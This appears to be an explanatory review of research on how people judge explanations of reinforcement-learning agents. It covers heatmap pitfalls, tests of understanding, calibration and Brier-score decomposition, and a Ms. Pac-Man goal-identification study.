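# Overconfidence in human judgements of explanations for AI agents: the gap between self-reported understanding and actual accuracy

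## AI agents, their explanations, and what it means to understand one

An AI agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal, such as a program that plays a video game or a language model that books a train ticket through a web browser. Most agents choose their actions with a neural network, and a person who looks inside it sees only a very large collection of numbers. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build tools that produce explanations, which are pictures or text that convey why an agent acts as it does. Studies of how people use explanations repeatedly find that people's sense of having understood an agent is a poor guide to what they know about it.

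In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball slips behind it and clears the top rows. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined a trained Breakout agent with a heatmap, a picture that colours the parts of the screen to which the agent's choices are most sensitive. The heatmap highlighted the tunnel. Anyone who knows the game will conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, and this was already a popular reading among researchers. Atrey and colleagues tested it by mirroring the bricks from left to right, and in another version they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. If the agent aimed at tunnels, the highlight should have followed the tunnel to its new position, but it did not. When they slid the wall sideways, the highlight faded in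 one direction and strengthened in the other. The highlight depended heavily on position on the screen, and the tunnel itself did not explain the pattern.

The people who draw such conclusions are often specialists. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made claims about agents based on heatmaps, 46 in total. The researchers who made these claims had done a further or more direct experiment for only three of them. They were confident enough to publish, though nobody measured how confident they were.

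People who have seen an explanation of an AI agent often report that they understand the agent. But when researchers ask them to predict its next action, name its goal or find its mistake, many do little better than chance.

### Agent, policy and reward

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial, error and numerical feedback. At each step the agent is in a state, such as the positions of everything on a game board. It picks an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, write this as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S and A are the possible states and actions, T gives the probability of each next state after each action, R is the function that gives the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards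 count for less.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses: π(s) is what it does in state s. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, set γ to 0.99 for their game-playing agents. A point a hundred steps away then still counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of a point now. This has a consequence for anyone trying to explain an agent. Much of the reason for a move can lie far ahead of it, so an accurate account of one move may leave most of the reason out.

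In this setting, an agent's goal is its reward function put into words, such as "eat as many dots as possible". A language-model agent fits this scheme more loosely. Its state is the text and web pages it receives, and its actions are clicks, commands and messages. But its goal comes partly from written instructions and partly from several rounds of training, and there may be no single reward function that an investigator could look up.

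### Forms of explanation

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared four forms of explanation for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). The top four rows below show these forms, and there are at least three more in the wider literature. The examples are simplified.

| Form | Example |
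|---|---|
| Heatmap | The game screen with a bright patch over the ghost nearest to Ms. Pac-Man |
| Description of the next action | "Ms. Pac-Man will move left." |
| Forecast of future rewards | A chart with a sentence: about one point on each of the next ten steps, then nothing up to step 40 |
| Video of similar past behaviour | A clip from the agent's training that starts on a nearly identical screen |
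| Generated sentence | "It built supply depots and not barracks because more depots will help it destroy more enemy units." |
| Formal rule | "Whenever a ghost comes within three squares, the distance to it grows within two steps." |
| Written trace | "The 9.40 train is cheapest. I will open that page and choose a seat." |

These explanations cover different spans of time. A heatmap and a next-action description concern a single decision, while a reward forecast or a video covers a stretch of future play. They also differ in how much they leave the reader to work out. The generated sentence, from Madumal and colleagues' work on the strategy game StarCraft II, gives the reader a ready-made reason. Their program traces a chain of causes from each action to the rewards it leads to, compares the chain for the action taken with the chain for the action the user asked about, and fills a sentence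 template with the difference. A written trace also seems to give a ready-made reason, but Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found that people are bad at telling which of its steps influenced later ones.

A heatmap leaves nearly all the interpreting to the reader, as its construction makes plain. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region of the screen around a point (i, j), run the network again, and measure how far its output moves:

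S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Here I is the original sequence of screens, I′ is the same sequence with the blur applied to the current screen, and π_u stands for the scores the network gives each action before converting them into probabilities. The method repeats this calculation across the screen in patches of five pixels and shows a high S as a bright spot, but the formula has no terms for balls, tunnels or intentions.

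Such a picture can still be useful. Greydanus and colleagues had watched their Pong agent win with a shot that its opponent could not return, and had concluded that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the heatmap, which showed that the agent was sensitive to little besides its own paddle while lining up the shot, not even to the ball. They now thought that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this particular opponent was entirely predictable. That may well be right, and it is more useful to know than the story about luring. But they reached this interpretation by watching videos and noting what stood out, so it needs the same kind of check that Atrey and colleagues gave to the tunnel.

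Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drives the system's behaviour. Some papers call it correctness or fidelity. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of method for estimating it. In one, researchers remove parts of the input in the order of importance given by the explanation, and check whether the system's output degrades as it should. In the other, they build artificial data in which they know the decisive region, and measure how much of it the explanation highlights. The two kinds of method can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

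A reader can misunderstand an explanation even when it is faithful to the agent. The Breakout heatmap may have been an entirely faithful record of which pixels affected the network, but the "tunnel" was the viewer's own interpretation of those pixels, and it was mistaken. Atrey and colleagues found something similar in Amidar, a maze game in which the heatmap highlighted the displayed score throughout play. They tried resetting the score at intervals, randomising it, freezing it and making it count down. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the heatmaps stayed much alike, so a viewer could not have told from them how the agent was using the score, or whether it was using it at all.

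### Four things that studies measure

Researchers usually judge whether an explanation works by asking the people who read it. Their questions cover several different things, which papers do not always distinguish.

Researchers usually use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale to measure how much people like an explanation. People rate how much they agree that the explanation is satisfying, sufficiently detailed and complete. In the version that Baer and colleagues adapted, people also rate whether they understand how the AI works. A total score on such a scale would combine how much people like the explanation with how well they believe they understand the AI. Baer and colleagues analysed each item separately.

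Some studies ask people how easy they find an explanation. Towers and colleagues asked, "How easy was it to identify the agent's goal based on the explanation provided?", with answers from "Very Difficult" to "Very Easy". In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021), a study of agents that play text adventures, readers rated the statement "This explanation is easy to understand". The first item is about the effort of working out a goal, while the second is about the effort of following a text, which a reader can do even when the text describes the agent wrongly.

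A person may also believe that they understand the agent, which is self-reported understanding in the strict sense. Towers and colleagues asked "How well did the explanation help you understand the agent's goal?", on a scale from "Did Not Understand At All" to "Completely Understood". In the text-adventure study, readers rated whether they could understand why the agent took its particular sequence of actions, given what they knew of the goal. They also rated a statement that began "I am confident that I can get the same score as the agent", which is a prediction of their own performance. A researcher could check that prediction by having them play the game.

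Tested understanding is the ability to do something with an explanation. It differs in kind from self-reported understanding because it can be checked against a right answer. Gyevnar and Towers, whose list of tests appears below, call an explanation's power to affect what people do "actionability".

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers that evaluated explanations with human participants, for many kinds of AI system. Explanations tended to raise subjective understanding, but their effects on objective understanding were mixed. Few of these papers could show a gap between the two, since the survey lists 22 under subjective understanding and 25 under objective understanding, with only nine in both lists. There is even less evidence for agents in particular. Towers and colleagues cite a review of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement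 learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

Ratings are still useful. They show whether people dislike a tool or find it exhausting, either of which would stop them from adopting it, and they are the only way to learn what people believe about their own understanding. They become a problem when a paper uses high ratings as evidence that readers have learned how the agent behaves.

### Five tests, tried on one soldier

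Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, collected five measures for debugging, a term they use for both checking an agent before release and investigating a fault afterwards. They illustrate the measures with a small grid world of trees, rocks, water and bridges. Farmers grow crops, skeletons try to kill everyone, and soldiers protect the farmers and kill the skeletons. The agent controls one soldier, which can move in four directions or attack. In their example scene, a villager stands in the north-east of the map and skeletons are closing in.

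In next-action prediction, also called forward simulation, a participant receives the state s and an explanation of the policy, and must predict π(s). The options are north, south, east, west and attack, and the right answer is north, towards the threatened villager. The researcher can easily check the answer by running the policy. But a participant who guesses has a one in five chance of being right, and one who ignores the explanation and assumes that soldiers guard villagers will do a good deal better. For this reason Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition with no explanation in every study. They also doubt the test's value for long stretches of behaviour, because an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal, and someone who can predict each one may still not understand the behaviour as a whole.

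Goal prediction, or goal identification, tests whether a participant can tell what an agent is trying to achieve in the long run. The researcher writes several reward functions R₁, R₂, …, R_N, trains a separate soldier on each, shows the participant one soldier with an explanation, and offers a list of goals: protect the villager, only kill skeletons, die as soon as possible. A participant can choose the right goal without knowing which route the soldier will take. The answer counted as correct is the goal the soldier was trained on, but a soldier that learned badly may not pursue that goal very well. Towers and colleagues raise this problem about their own agents, which occasionally made moves that looked poor to a person who knew the goal.

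Sub-goal prediction falls between the two. Participants predict what the soldier is trying to do over the next handful of moves, such as cross the nearest bridge, attack the skeleton in front of it or head for the skeletons' cave. This is probably closest to what a developer wants to know in practice, but it is the hardest to score. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for establishing an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label the scenes by hand. A participant who disagrees with a label then counts as wrong, even if the label is incorrect.

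In the counterfactual test, the participant identifies a change that would make the soldier act differently. Formally, the participant looks for an altered state s′ where π(s′) ≠ π(s), or where π(s′) equals a particular action. The choices might be to remove the nearest skeleton, remove the farther bridge or move the villager. In this scene, if the villager were three tiles closer, the soldier could protect the villager more easily and would have time to attack the nearest skeleton. Researchers can verify an answer by running the policy on the altered board, although finding the smallest change that works requires a lot of computation. A participant may also know one change that would alter the soldier's action without knowing why it does.

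Time taken is the easiest measure to record, because the survey software logs it without participants noticing. It roughly indicates how much mental effort an explanation requires. However, it is very noisy, and it cannot distinguish a participant who quickly and correctly predicted that the soldier would go north from one who just as quickly and wrongly answered "attack".

### Understanding as a set of abilities

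All of these tests except the timer fit a view, which has support in philosophy, psychology and education research, that understanding an agent means being able to do certain things with regard to it. One version distinguishes six abilities, from least to most demanding: recognising what the colours on the soldier's heatmap stand for, assessing whether its last move was a blunder, predicting its next move, intervening to change what it does, explaining its behaviour in one's own words, and designing such a soldier from scratch. This view is practical because an investigator can measure abilities and ask which of them a given job requires. A supervisor who has to stop the soldier in time needs to predict and assess, while the engineer who has to repair it needs to intervene.

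Some accounts of understanding include more than abilities. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) separates "enabledness", which is knowing how to do or decide something, from "comprehension", which is knowing that something is so, and allows both to range from shallow to deep. An older philosophical tradition holds that only a true explanation can provide understanding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, contrasts that tradition with a much less demanding "functional" understanding, which is knowing which inputs go with which outputs, and suggests that this might be enough for most users. Since there is no settled definition, the abilities view has to be judged by how well it handles difficult cases.

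A person can predict an agent's actions correctly by the wrong rule. Suppose a reader believes the soldier always heads for the nearest bridge, when it actually heads for the villager. If the villager has stood on the far side of that bridge in every scene so far, all her predictions will have been correct. Participants did something like this in the experiment by Baer and colleagues. Of the 23 people who predicted best with fully correct explanations, nine named the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, though some of them may only have struggled to put it into words. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the general objection that replicating a process does not imply understanding it. It cites the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but knows no Chinese.

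A defender of the abilities view can reply that the bridge reader never had the ability to predict the soldier, only to predict it in scenes of one kind. She fails when the villager is on the near side of the water, much as the reading of the Breakout heatmap failed once the tunnel moved. This reply seems good wherever a scene that would expose the error exists and somebody thinks to include it. Prediction tests could never expose a wrong rule that gives the right answer in every scene, but the error should still show when the person who holds the rule tries to change the soldier's behaviour and adjusts the wrong thing. The experimenter has to vary the scenes, because a high score on twenty similar ones supports little more than a claim about scenes of that sort.

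Another difficulty is that an explanation can give away the answer. If it reads "the soldier will move north", participants can predict the next action just by repeating what they read. Other explanations reveal the answer less obviously. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes, as a baseline, explanations that give the agent's average estimate of future reward for each choice, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. Anyone who saw those numbers before the question and knew that the agent prefers the larger could predict its action. Gyevnar and Towers accept that three of their tests limit which explanations researchers can fairly evaluate. Next-action prediction excludes explanations that name the action, goal prediction excludes those that fully describe the goal, and counterfactual explanations often contain the answer to the counterfactual question.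 They regard sub-goal prediction as free of this bias, but it is also the test without a reliable answer key.

On the abilities view, copying an answer from the page shows only that a person can read. An explanation that states the next action correctly is still useful to a debugger, who normally has it open on the screen, but the more important test is whether it helps with questions it does not answer outright. Baer and colleagues built their task around such questions. Their heatmap showed where on a curve the decisive feature lay but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants had to look at the curve to predict the AI's decision.

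A person can also know an agent's next move without knowing its goal. She may know that the soldier will go north and which skeleton and villager influence that choice. But a soldier that protects villagers would go north, and so might one that hunts skeletons or one that is trying to die and heads for the nearest enemy. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people who saw a description of the agent's next action picked its goal correctly 28.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Conversely, someone can know that the soldier guards the villager without knowing which bridge it will choose.

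The abilities view allows a reader to have some of the abilities involved in understanding an agent without having the others. On this view, "I understand the agent" is incomplete unless it specifies which ability is meant. A reader who can predict the agent's next move may tick "Completely Understood" in good faith, with that ability in mind. If a researcher then tests her on the agent's goal and she gets it wrong, the result does not quite show that she misjudged her own understanding. To show that, the researcher has to ask how sure she is of one particular answer and then check that answer.

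## How confidence is scored against accuracy

Researchers score confidence over many answers, because one wrong answer doesn't show that someone was overconfident. A reviewer who is 80% sure which goal an agent is pursuing may have judged her own knowledge well even if she is wrong, since someone who is 80% sure should be wrong one time in five. The scoring methods come mostly from weather forecasting and from psychology experiments with quiz questions.

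### Calibration and overconfidence

A person is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often she is right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines this over the long run, so that 80% of the statements to which she gives a probability of 80% should turn out to be true. A researcher tests this by collecting many answers with a confidence attached to each, grouping them by confidence (60 to 69%, 70 to 79% and so on), and calculating the share of right answers in each group. Plotting that share against the group's average confidence gives a calibration curve. A calibrated person's curve runs along the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean she was right less often than she expected.

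Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. A reviewer who averages 75% confidence and is right 60% of the time is 15 points overconfident. A negative figure means underconfidence. Because the score is an average over all the answers, it can hide large errors. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in 50 answers and gets 30 right, then is 60% confident in another 50 and gets 45 right. Her average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so her overconfidence is zero, even though her confidence was 30 points too high on the first 50 answers and 30 points too low on the other 50.

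In the classic experiments, people chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then gave a probability between 50% and 100% that they had chosen correctly. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise the typical results. People were right about 60% of the time when they said 70%, and about 75% of the time when they said 90%. When they said they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, yet they were confident enough to bet money on those answers.

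Calibration is a property of one person, but few people answer enough questions to give a stable calibration curve, so researchers usually pool many people's answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that when there are only a few questions, one or two deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, can make a group look overconfident. The same could happen in a study of explanations that uses only a few agents. If one agent learned badly and appears to be pursuing a different goal, most participants will confidently give the wrong answer.

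### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score measures how far a person's stated probabilities were from what actually happened. For N answers it is

B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the person gave to answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

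This score also rewards honest reports of confidence. If a person believes her answer has probability p of being right and reports f, her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². This is lowest when f equals p, so overstating or understating her confidence makes her expected score worse.

A single score does not show where somebody went wrong, but a method that Murphy published in 1973 splits it into three parts. Sort the answers into groups so that all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence. Group k has nₖ answers with confidence fₖ, of which a share ōₖ are right, and ō is the share right overall. Then

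B = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term, reliability, measures calibration as the average squared gap between the confidence a person stated and how often they were right, so a high value is bad despite the name. The second, resolution, measures how much the groups differ in accuracy. The formula subtracts it, so a high value is good. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the overall share of right answers and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when that share is half. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, explain that resolution can never exceed uncertainty. Dividing resolution by uncertainty therefore gives a figure between 0 and 1, which researchers can use to compare groups of people whose accuracy differs. They add that reliability and resolution scores above 0.10 are rare in practice.

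Reliability squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it is the same whether the person was overconfident or underconfident. Resolution is high whenever accuracy differs between confidence levels, even if accuracy is lower when confidence is higher. The reviewer who was right on 30 of 50 answers at 90% confidence and 45 of 50 at 60% has a resolution of 0.0225, although anyone who trusted her more when she was more confident would have done worse. It is best to look at the calibration curve as well, because it shows the direction in both cases.

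### Two reviewers with the same overconfidence

Two hypothetical reviewers each examine 100 failed runs of an agent. For each run, they read an explanation and choose the cause of the failure from four options. Each reviewer is 90% confident in 50 answers and 60% confident in the other 50. Reviewer A gets 30 right in each group. Reviewer B gets 40 right in the 90% group and 20 right in the 60% group. Both have an average confidence of 75% but are right only 60% of the time, so both are overconfident by 15 percentage points.

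A's Brier score is 0.285 per verdict and B's is 0.225. A's 90% group contributes 30 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 = 16.5 and her 60% group contributes 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 12, for a total of 28.5 over 100 verdicts. The same sum for B is 8.5 + 14 = 22.5. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both. The table shows the other parts of the score and the effect of subtracting 15 points from every rating.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
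|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 75% | 60% | 0.045 | 0 | 0.285 |
| A, less 15 points | 60% | 60% | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2625 |
| Reviewer B | 75% | 60% | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.225 |
| B, less 15 points | 60% | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.2025 |

B's ratings are useful to anyone deciding which verdicts to trust. Suppose a manager has time to recheck 50 verdicts from each reviewer and picks the ones they marked 60%. She will find 30 of B's 40 mistakes but only 20 of A's 40, which is what she could expect from picking 50 verdicts at random.

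Subtracting 15 points from every rating removes both reviewers' overconfidence but does not improve A's resolution, because the same verdicts stay grouped together. No other correction to her ratings would improve it either. The best one replaces them all with 60%, which gives a score of 0.24 and discards the distinction she was trying to make. The best correction for B changes the ratings to 80% and 40%, for a score of 0.20.

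Calibration and resolution can change separately. Baranski and Petrusic found that giving people feedback after every trial on difficult perceptual tasks improved their resolution but had no effect on their calibration.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for several errors, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts into three kinds. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one actually did, like a student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking one did better than other people. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. To measure overprecision, researchers often ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some number, such as the length of the Nile. People's ranges contain the right number less than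 half the time.

These errors do not always go together. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors tend to reverse. Moore and Healy describe a study in which students, on average, gave themselves only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. So a reviewer who overestimates how many of an agent's faults she found does not necessarily think she is better than her colleagues, and she may be willing to ask one of them for a second opinion.

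In most studies of overestimation, people rate how sure they are of each answer. Moore and Healy point out that this mixes overestimation with overprecision, because being too certain of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right. Asking people how many answers they got right across a whole set separates the two. For example, a student who is too certain that she failed an exam she passed is overprecise, but she underestimates her score.

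Studies of explanations mostly measure confidence in single answers, if they measure it at all. Towers and colleagues, for example, asked people how confident they were about the goal they had picked for Ms. Pac-Man. Answers to that question cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, and they do not measure overplacement. The text-adventure study came closer to measuring overplacement by asking readers whether they could match the agent's score, but this compared them with a machine rather than with other people.

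*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews several studies of people working with AI assistance. In one, Fernandes and colleagues gave people logical reasoning problems to solve with a language model's help. Participants' scores rose by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Steyvers and colleagues studied something closer to resolution, and found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The illusion of explanatory depth is also a form of overestimation, but people overestimate how well they could explain something rather than how many questions they would get right.

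### Hard tasks, easy tasks and noise

In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Baranski and Petrusic also found it in perception when they asked people to compare how far two lines on a screen were from a central marker.

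Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, the students estimated their scores. They were paid partly for the accuracy of these estimates, under a rule much like the Brier score that rewarded honest probabilities.

| Quiz | Average estimated score | Average actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.64 | 8.86 |
| Medium | 5.93 | 5.92 |
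| Hard | 1.50 | 0.71 |

On the hard quizzes, students thought they had got about twice as many right as they had. Moore and Healy argue that sensible people would make errors of this kind. A student who has just finished a quiz has only a rough impression of how she did, so she should combine it with what she expected beforehand:

estimated score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w on her prior expectation lies between 0 and 1, and is larger the less she can rely on her impression of how she did. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, and w is 0.2. If her impression is that she got 1 on a hard quiz, her estimate is 1.8. If it is that she got 9 on an easy quiz, her estimate is 8.2. She overestimates her score on the hard quiz and underestimates it on the easy one, even if she isn't vain.

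Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued that random error can make people look overconfident when their ratings are high and underconfident when they are low. Suppose a reviewer gives 300 verdicts: 100 with a 60% chance of being right, 100 with a 70% chance and 100 with an 80% chance. She knows these chances exactly but is careless in writing them down. Half the time she writes the correct figure, a quarter of the time she writes 10 points too many, and a quarter of the time 10 points too few. She will look overconfident when she writes 90%, because all those verdicts had an 80% chance of being right, and underconfident when she writes 50%, because all those had a 60% chance. Her average confidence still matches her accuracy.

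The errors in this example cancel out over the whole set, but they don't when the rating scale leaves room for error in only one direction. If a person has to choose between two answers and knows nothing, the honest rating is 50%, which is also the lowest the usual scale allows, so any error raises it. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) points out that when people get half or fewer of the questions right on this scale, their measured overconfidence can only be zero or positive. Someone who picked ratings at random between 50% and 100% would average 75%. She would appear 25 points overconfident on a task where she did no better than chance, and neither over- nor underconfident on a task where she got 75% right, which is about where the early experiments found the crossover.

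This matters for research on explanations because people's answers there are often close to chance. With four possible goals, chance is 25%. If the confidence scale starts at zero, people can be underconfident, but there are only 25 points below the correct rating and 75 above it, and random ratings would average 50%. The Ms. Pac-Man participants who saw next-action descriptions were 28.7% accurate, so any average confidence above that would count as overconfidence. It would be surprising if any group of volunteers rated answers they had just chosen that low. Finding overconfidence on a task like this therefore adds little to the finding that people could not do it.

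The hard-easy effect also appears in language models. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to estimate the probability that the guess was within a given margin of error. With a margin of one year, the models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 34.2% against a real probability of 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% against a real probability of 92.0%. An auditor who relies on a model's stated confidence should therefore be most suspicious on the hardest cases. The result also makes it less likely that the effect requires self-esteem, although the models may have learned the pattern from text written by people.

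### What noise leaves unexplained

Juslin and colleagues tested how much of the evidence still holds given these statistical criticisms. They gathered 130 sets of results from experiments with two-answer questions. In 35 of them, the researchers had drawn questions at random from a defined population, such as all pairs of German cities above a certain size. In the other 95, the researchers had selected questions another way or had not explained how. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 72% of the randomly drawn questions right and only 64% of the selected ones, so nearly all the overconfidence was in the selected sets. Among sets of equal difficulty, where people got about 65% right, overconfidence was still higher for selected questions (10 points) than for random ones (5 points).

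One proposed explanation is that quiz writers like surprising facts, so rules of thumb that normally work lead to wrong answers. This seems right to me, though incomplete, and it applies to agents too.

If a researcher chooses agents because they fail in ways nobody would guess, readers who use common sense will look overconfident, and the result will not apply to the agents companies normally deploy.

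The statistical criticisms do not account for all of the overconfidence. Even the random questions showed 5 points of overconfidence at that level of difficulty, though some of this may be due to the ends of the scale. Harvey (1997) objects that people who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to mean something different by the word than what psychologists had set out to explain. Moore and Healy admit that their theory does little to predict when people will be overprecise, and overprecision is the most persistent of the three errors.

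Noise also cannot easily explain a difference in confidence between two equally accurate groups. Suppose two groups see different explanations of the same agent, both pick its goal correctly 28% of the time, and one group is 20 points more confident. Task difficulty and the limits of the scale are the same for both, so something about its explanation has probably raised that group's confidence. This comparison is much more informative than either group's overconfidence alone.

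Whether noise or bias causes the overconfidence may not matter much to someone who has to act on a verdict. If the verdicts a reviewer gives with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, a company that relies on them to release an agent runs the same risk either way. Noise also lowers resolution, because it mixes good verdicts with bad ones at every level of confidence.

### Confidence expressed in words

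Many studies, including the Ms. Pac-Man study, measure confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident" instead of asking for a probability. Such a scale cannot establish overconfidence in the strict sense, because it gives no percentage to compare with accuracy. Suppose 100 people all tick "confident" and 70 of them are right. They were underconfident by 10 points if they meant 60%, but overconfident by 15 if they meant 85%. Coding the answers from 1 to 5 does not help, since nothing shows that a 4 means 80%. The midpoint is just as unclear, because on a question with four options it might mean a 50% chance of being right, a pure guess at 25%, or no opinion.

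Baranski and Petrusic discuss a similar problem in some of the oldest experiments on perception, where people rated their confidence with letters from "certain" down to "guess". On a two-answer question, "certain" means 100% and "guess" means 50%, so researchers can compare those two ratings with accuracy, but the letters in between have no definite meaning. A scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident" lacks even these two fixed points.

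When accuracy is near chance, a verbal scale can still suggest overconfidence, though it cannot measure how much. If most people tick "very confident" and 29% of them are right, they were too sure by almost any ordinary reading of that phrase.

Resolution, however, does not require percentages. Its formula uses only the number of answers in each group and the share of them that were right, so researchers can calculate it using the five labels as the groups. If people who tick "very confident" are right no more often than people who tick "unconfident", their confidence does not help identify which answers are right, whatever they meant by the labels. But people use the labels differently. A cautious expert's "confident" may mean the same as a bold novice's "very confident", so pooling their answers can hide real resolution within each person. Researchers can avoid this by collecting enough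 answers from each participant to compare their more confident answers with their less confident ones.

A verbal scale can also show that an explanation changed people's confidence. If researchers randomly assign participants to explanations, differences in how people use the words should roughly balance out between large groups. If one explanation then produces higher ratings but no more right answers, it has raised confidence without raising accuracy. This doesn't show which group was better calibrated, because the group with lower ratings might have been underconfident.

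Researchers can measure overconfidence itself with little extra effort. They can ask participants to give their confidence as a percentage with each answer, and remind them of the accuracy expected from pure guessing. Or, following Moore and Healy, they can ask participants after 20 predictions about an agent how many they think they got right.

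## An experiment on recognising an agent's goal from its explanation

The Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Towers and colleagues recorded accuracy, confidence and self-reported understanding for the same people, which few studies of explanations for agents have done. It appeared in October 2025 as an eight-page workshop paper. Towers's doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025), describes the same survey at greater length.

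In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents on this game, each with a different reward function.

| Goal | Reward | How often the reward comes |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | Every two or three steps |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or blue ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps |
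| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive | Every step |

The first three are goals a human player might have. The researchers added "lose a life" to see whether people can recognise an agent doing something no sensible player would do. To maximise its reward, this agent should run towards the ghosts but keep away from them while they are blue.

In each question, participants saw a game screen and an explanation of what one of the agents would do, and they chose that agent's goal from the list of four. Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time. The researchers used 20 screens and explained all four agents' decisions on each, giving 80 questions for each form of explanation. Five people answered each question, so there were 400 answers per form and 1,600 altogether.

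The 100 participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid surveys. All were in North America or the UK, spoke English as their first language and had finished secondary school. They answered four questions with each of the four explanations, in random order, and rated their confidence after every answer. After each set of four questions, they rated the explanation as a whole.

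*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had used a simpler version of this test. Its survey used a small Pacman maze with one ghost and one pill, and asked people whether an explanation came from an agent called HUNT, which won by eating the ghost, or from another called EAT. People guessing between two options are right half the time, so four options make it easier to tell knowledge from luck.

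### Two explanations of the future and two of the next move

Two of the explanations described only the agent's next move, which may fit several goals. The other two covered what would come after it.

The video showed the agent's behaviour during training, starting from a screen similar to the one in the question. It included no reasons for that behaviour, so participants had to infer the agent's goal from it.

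The reward forecast showed how much reward the agent expected on each of the next 40 steps. Agents of this kind normally calculate only a total for each action. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth one point each, or up to a treasure chest worth four points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the totals are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. These numbers are close, and they do not show that one route pays a little at every step while the other pays everything at the end. The researchers therefore retrained the network to output the parts of the total separately:

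Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + … + γ³⁹E[r₃₉] + E[all discounted reward from step 40 onwards]

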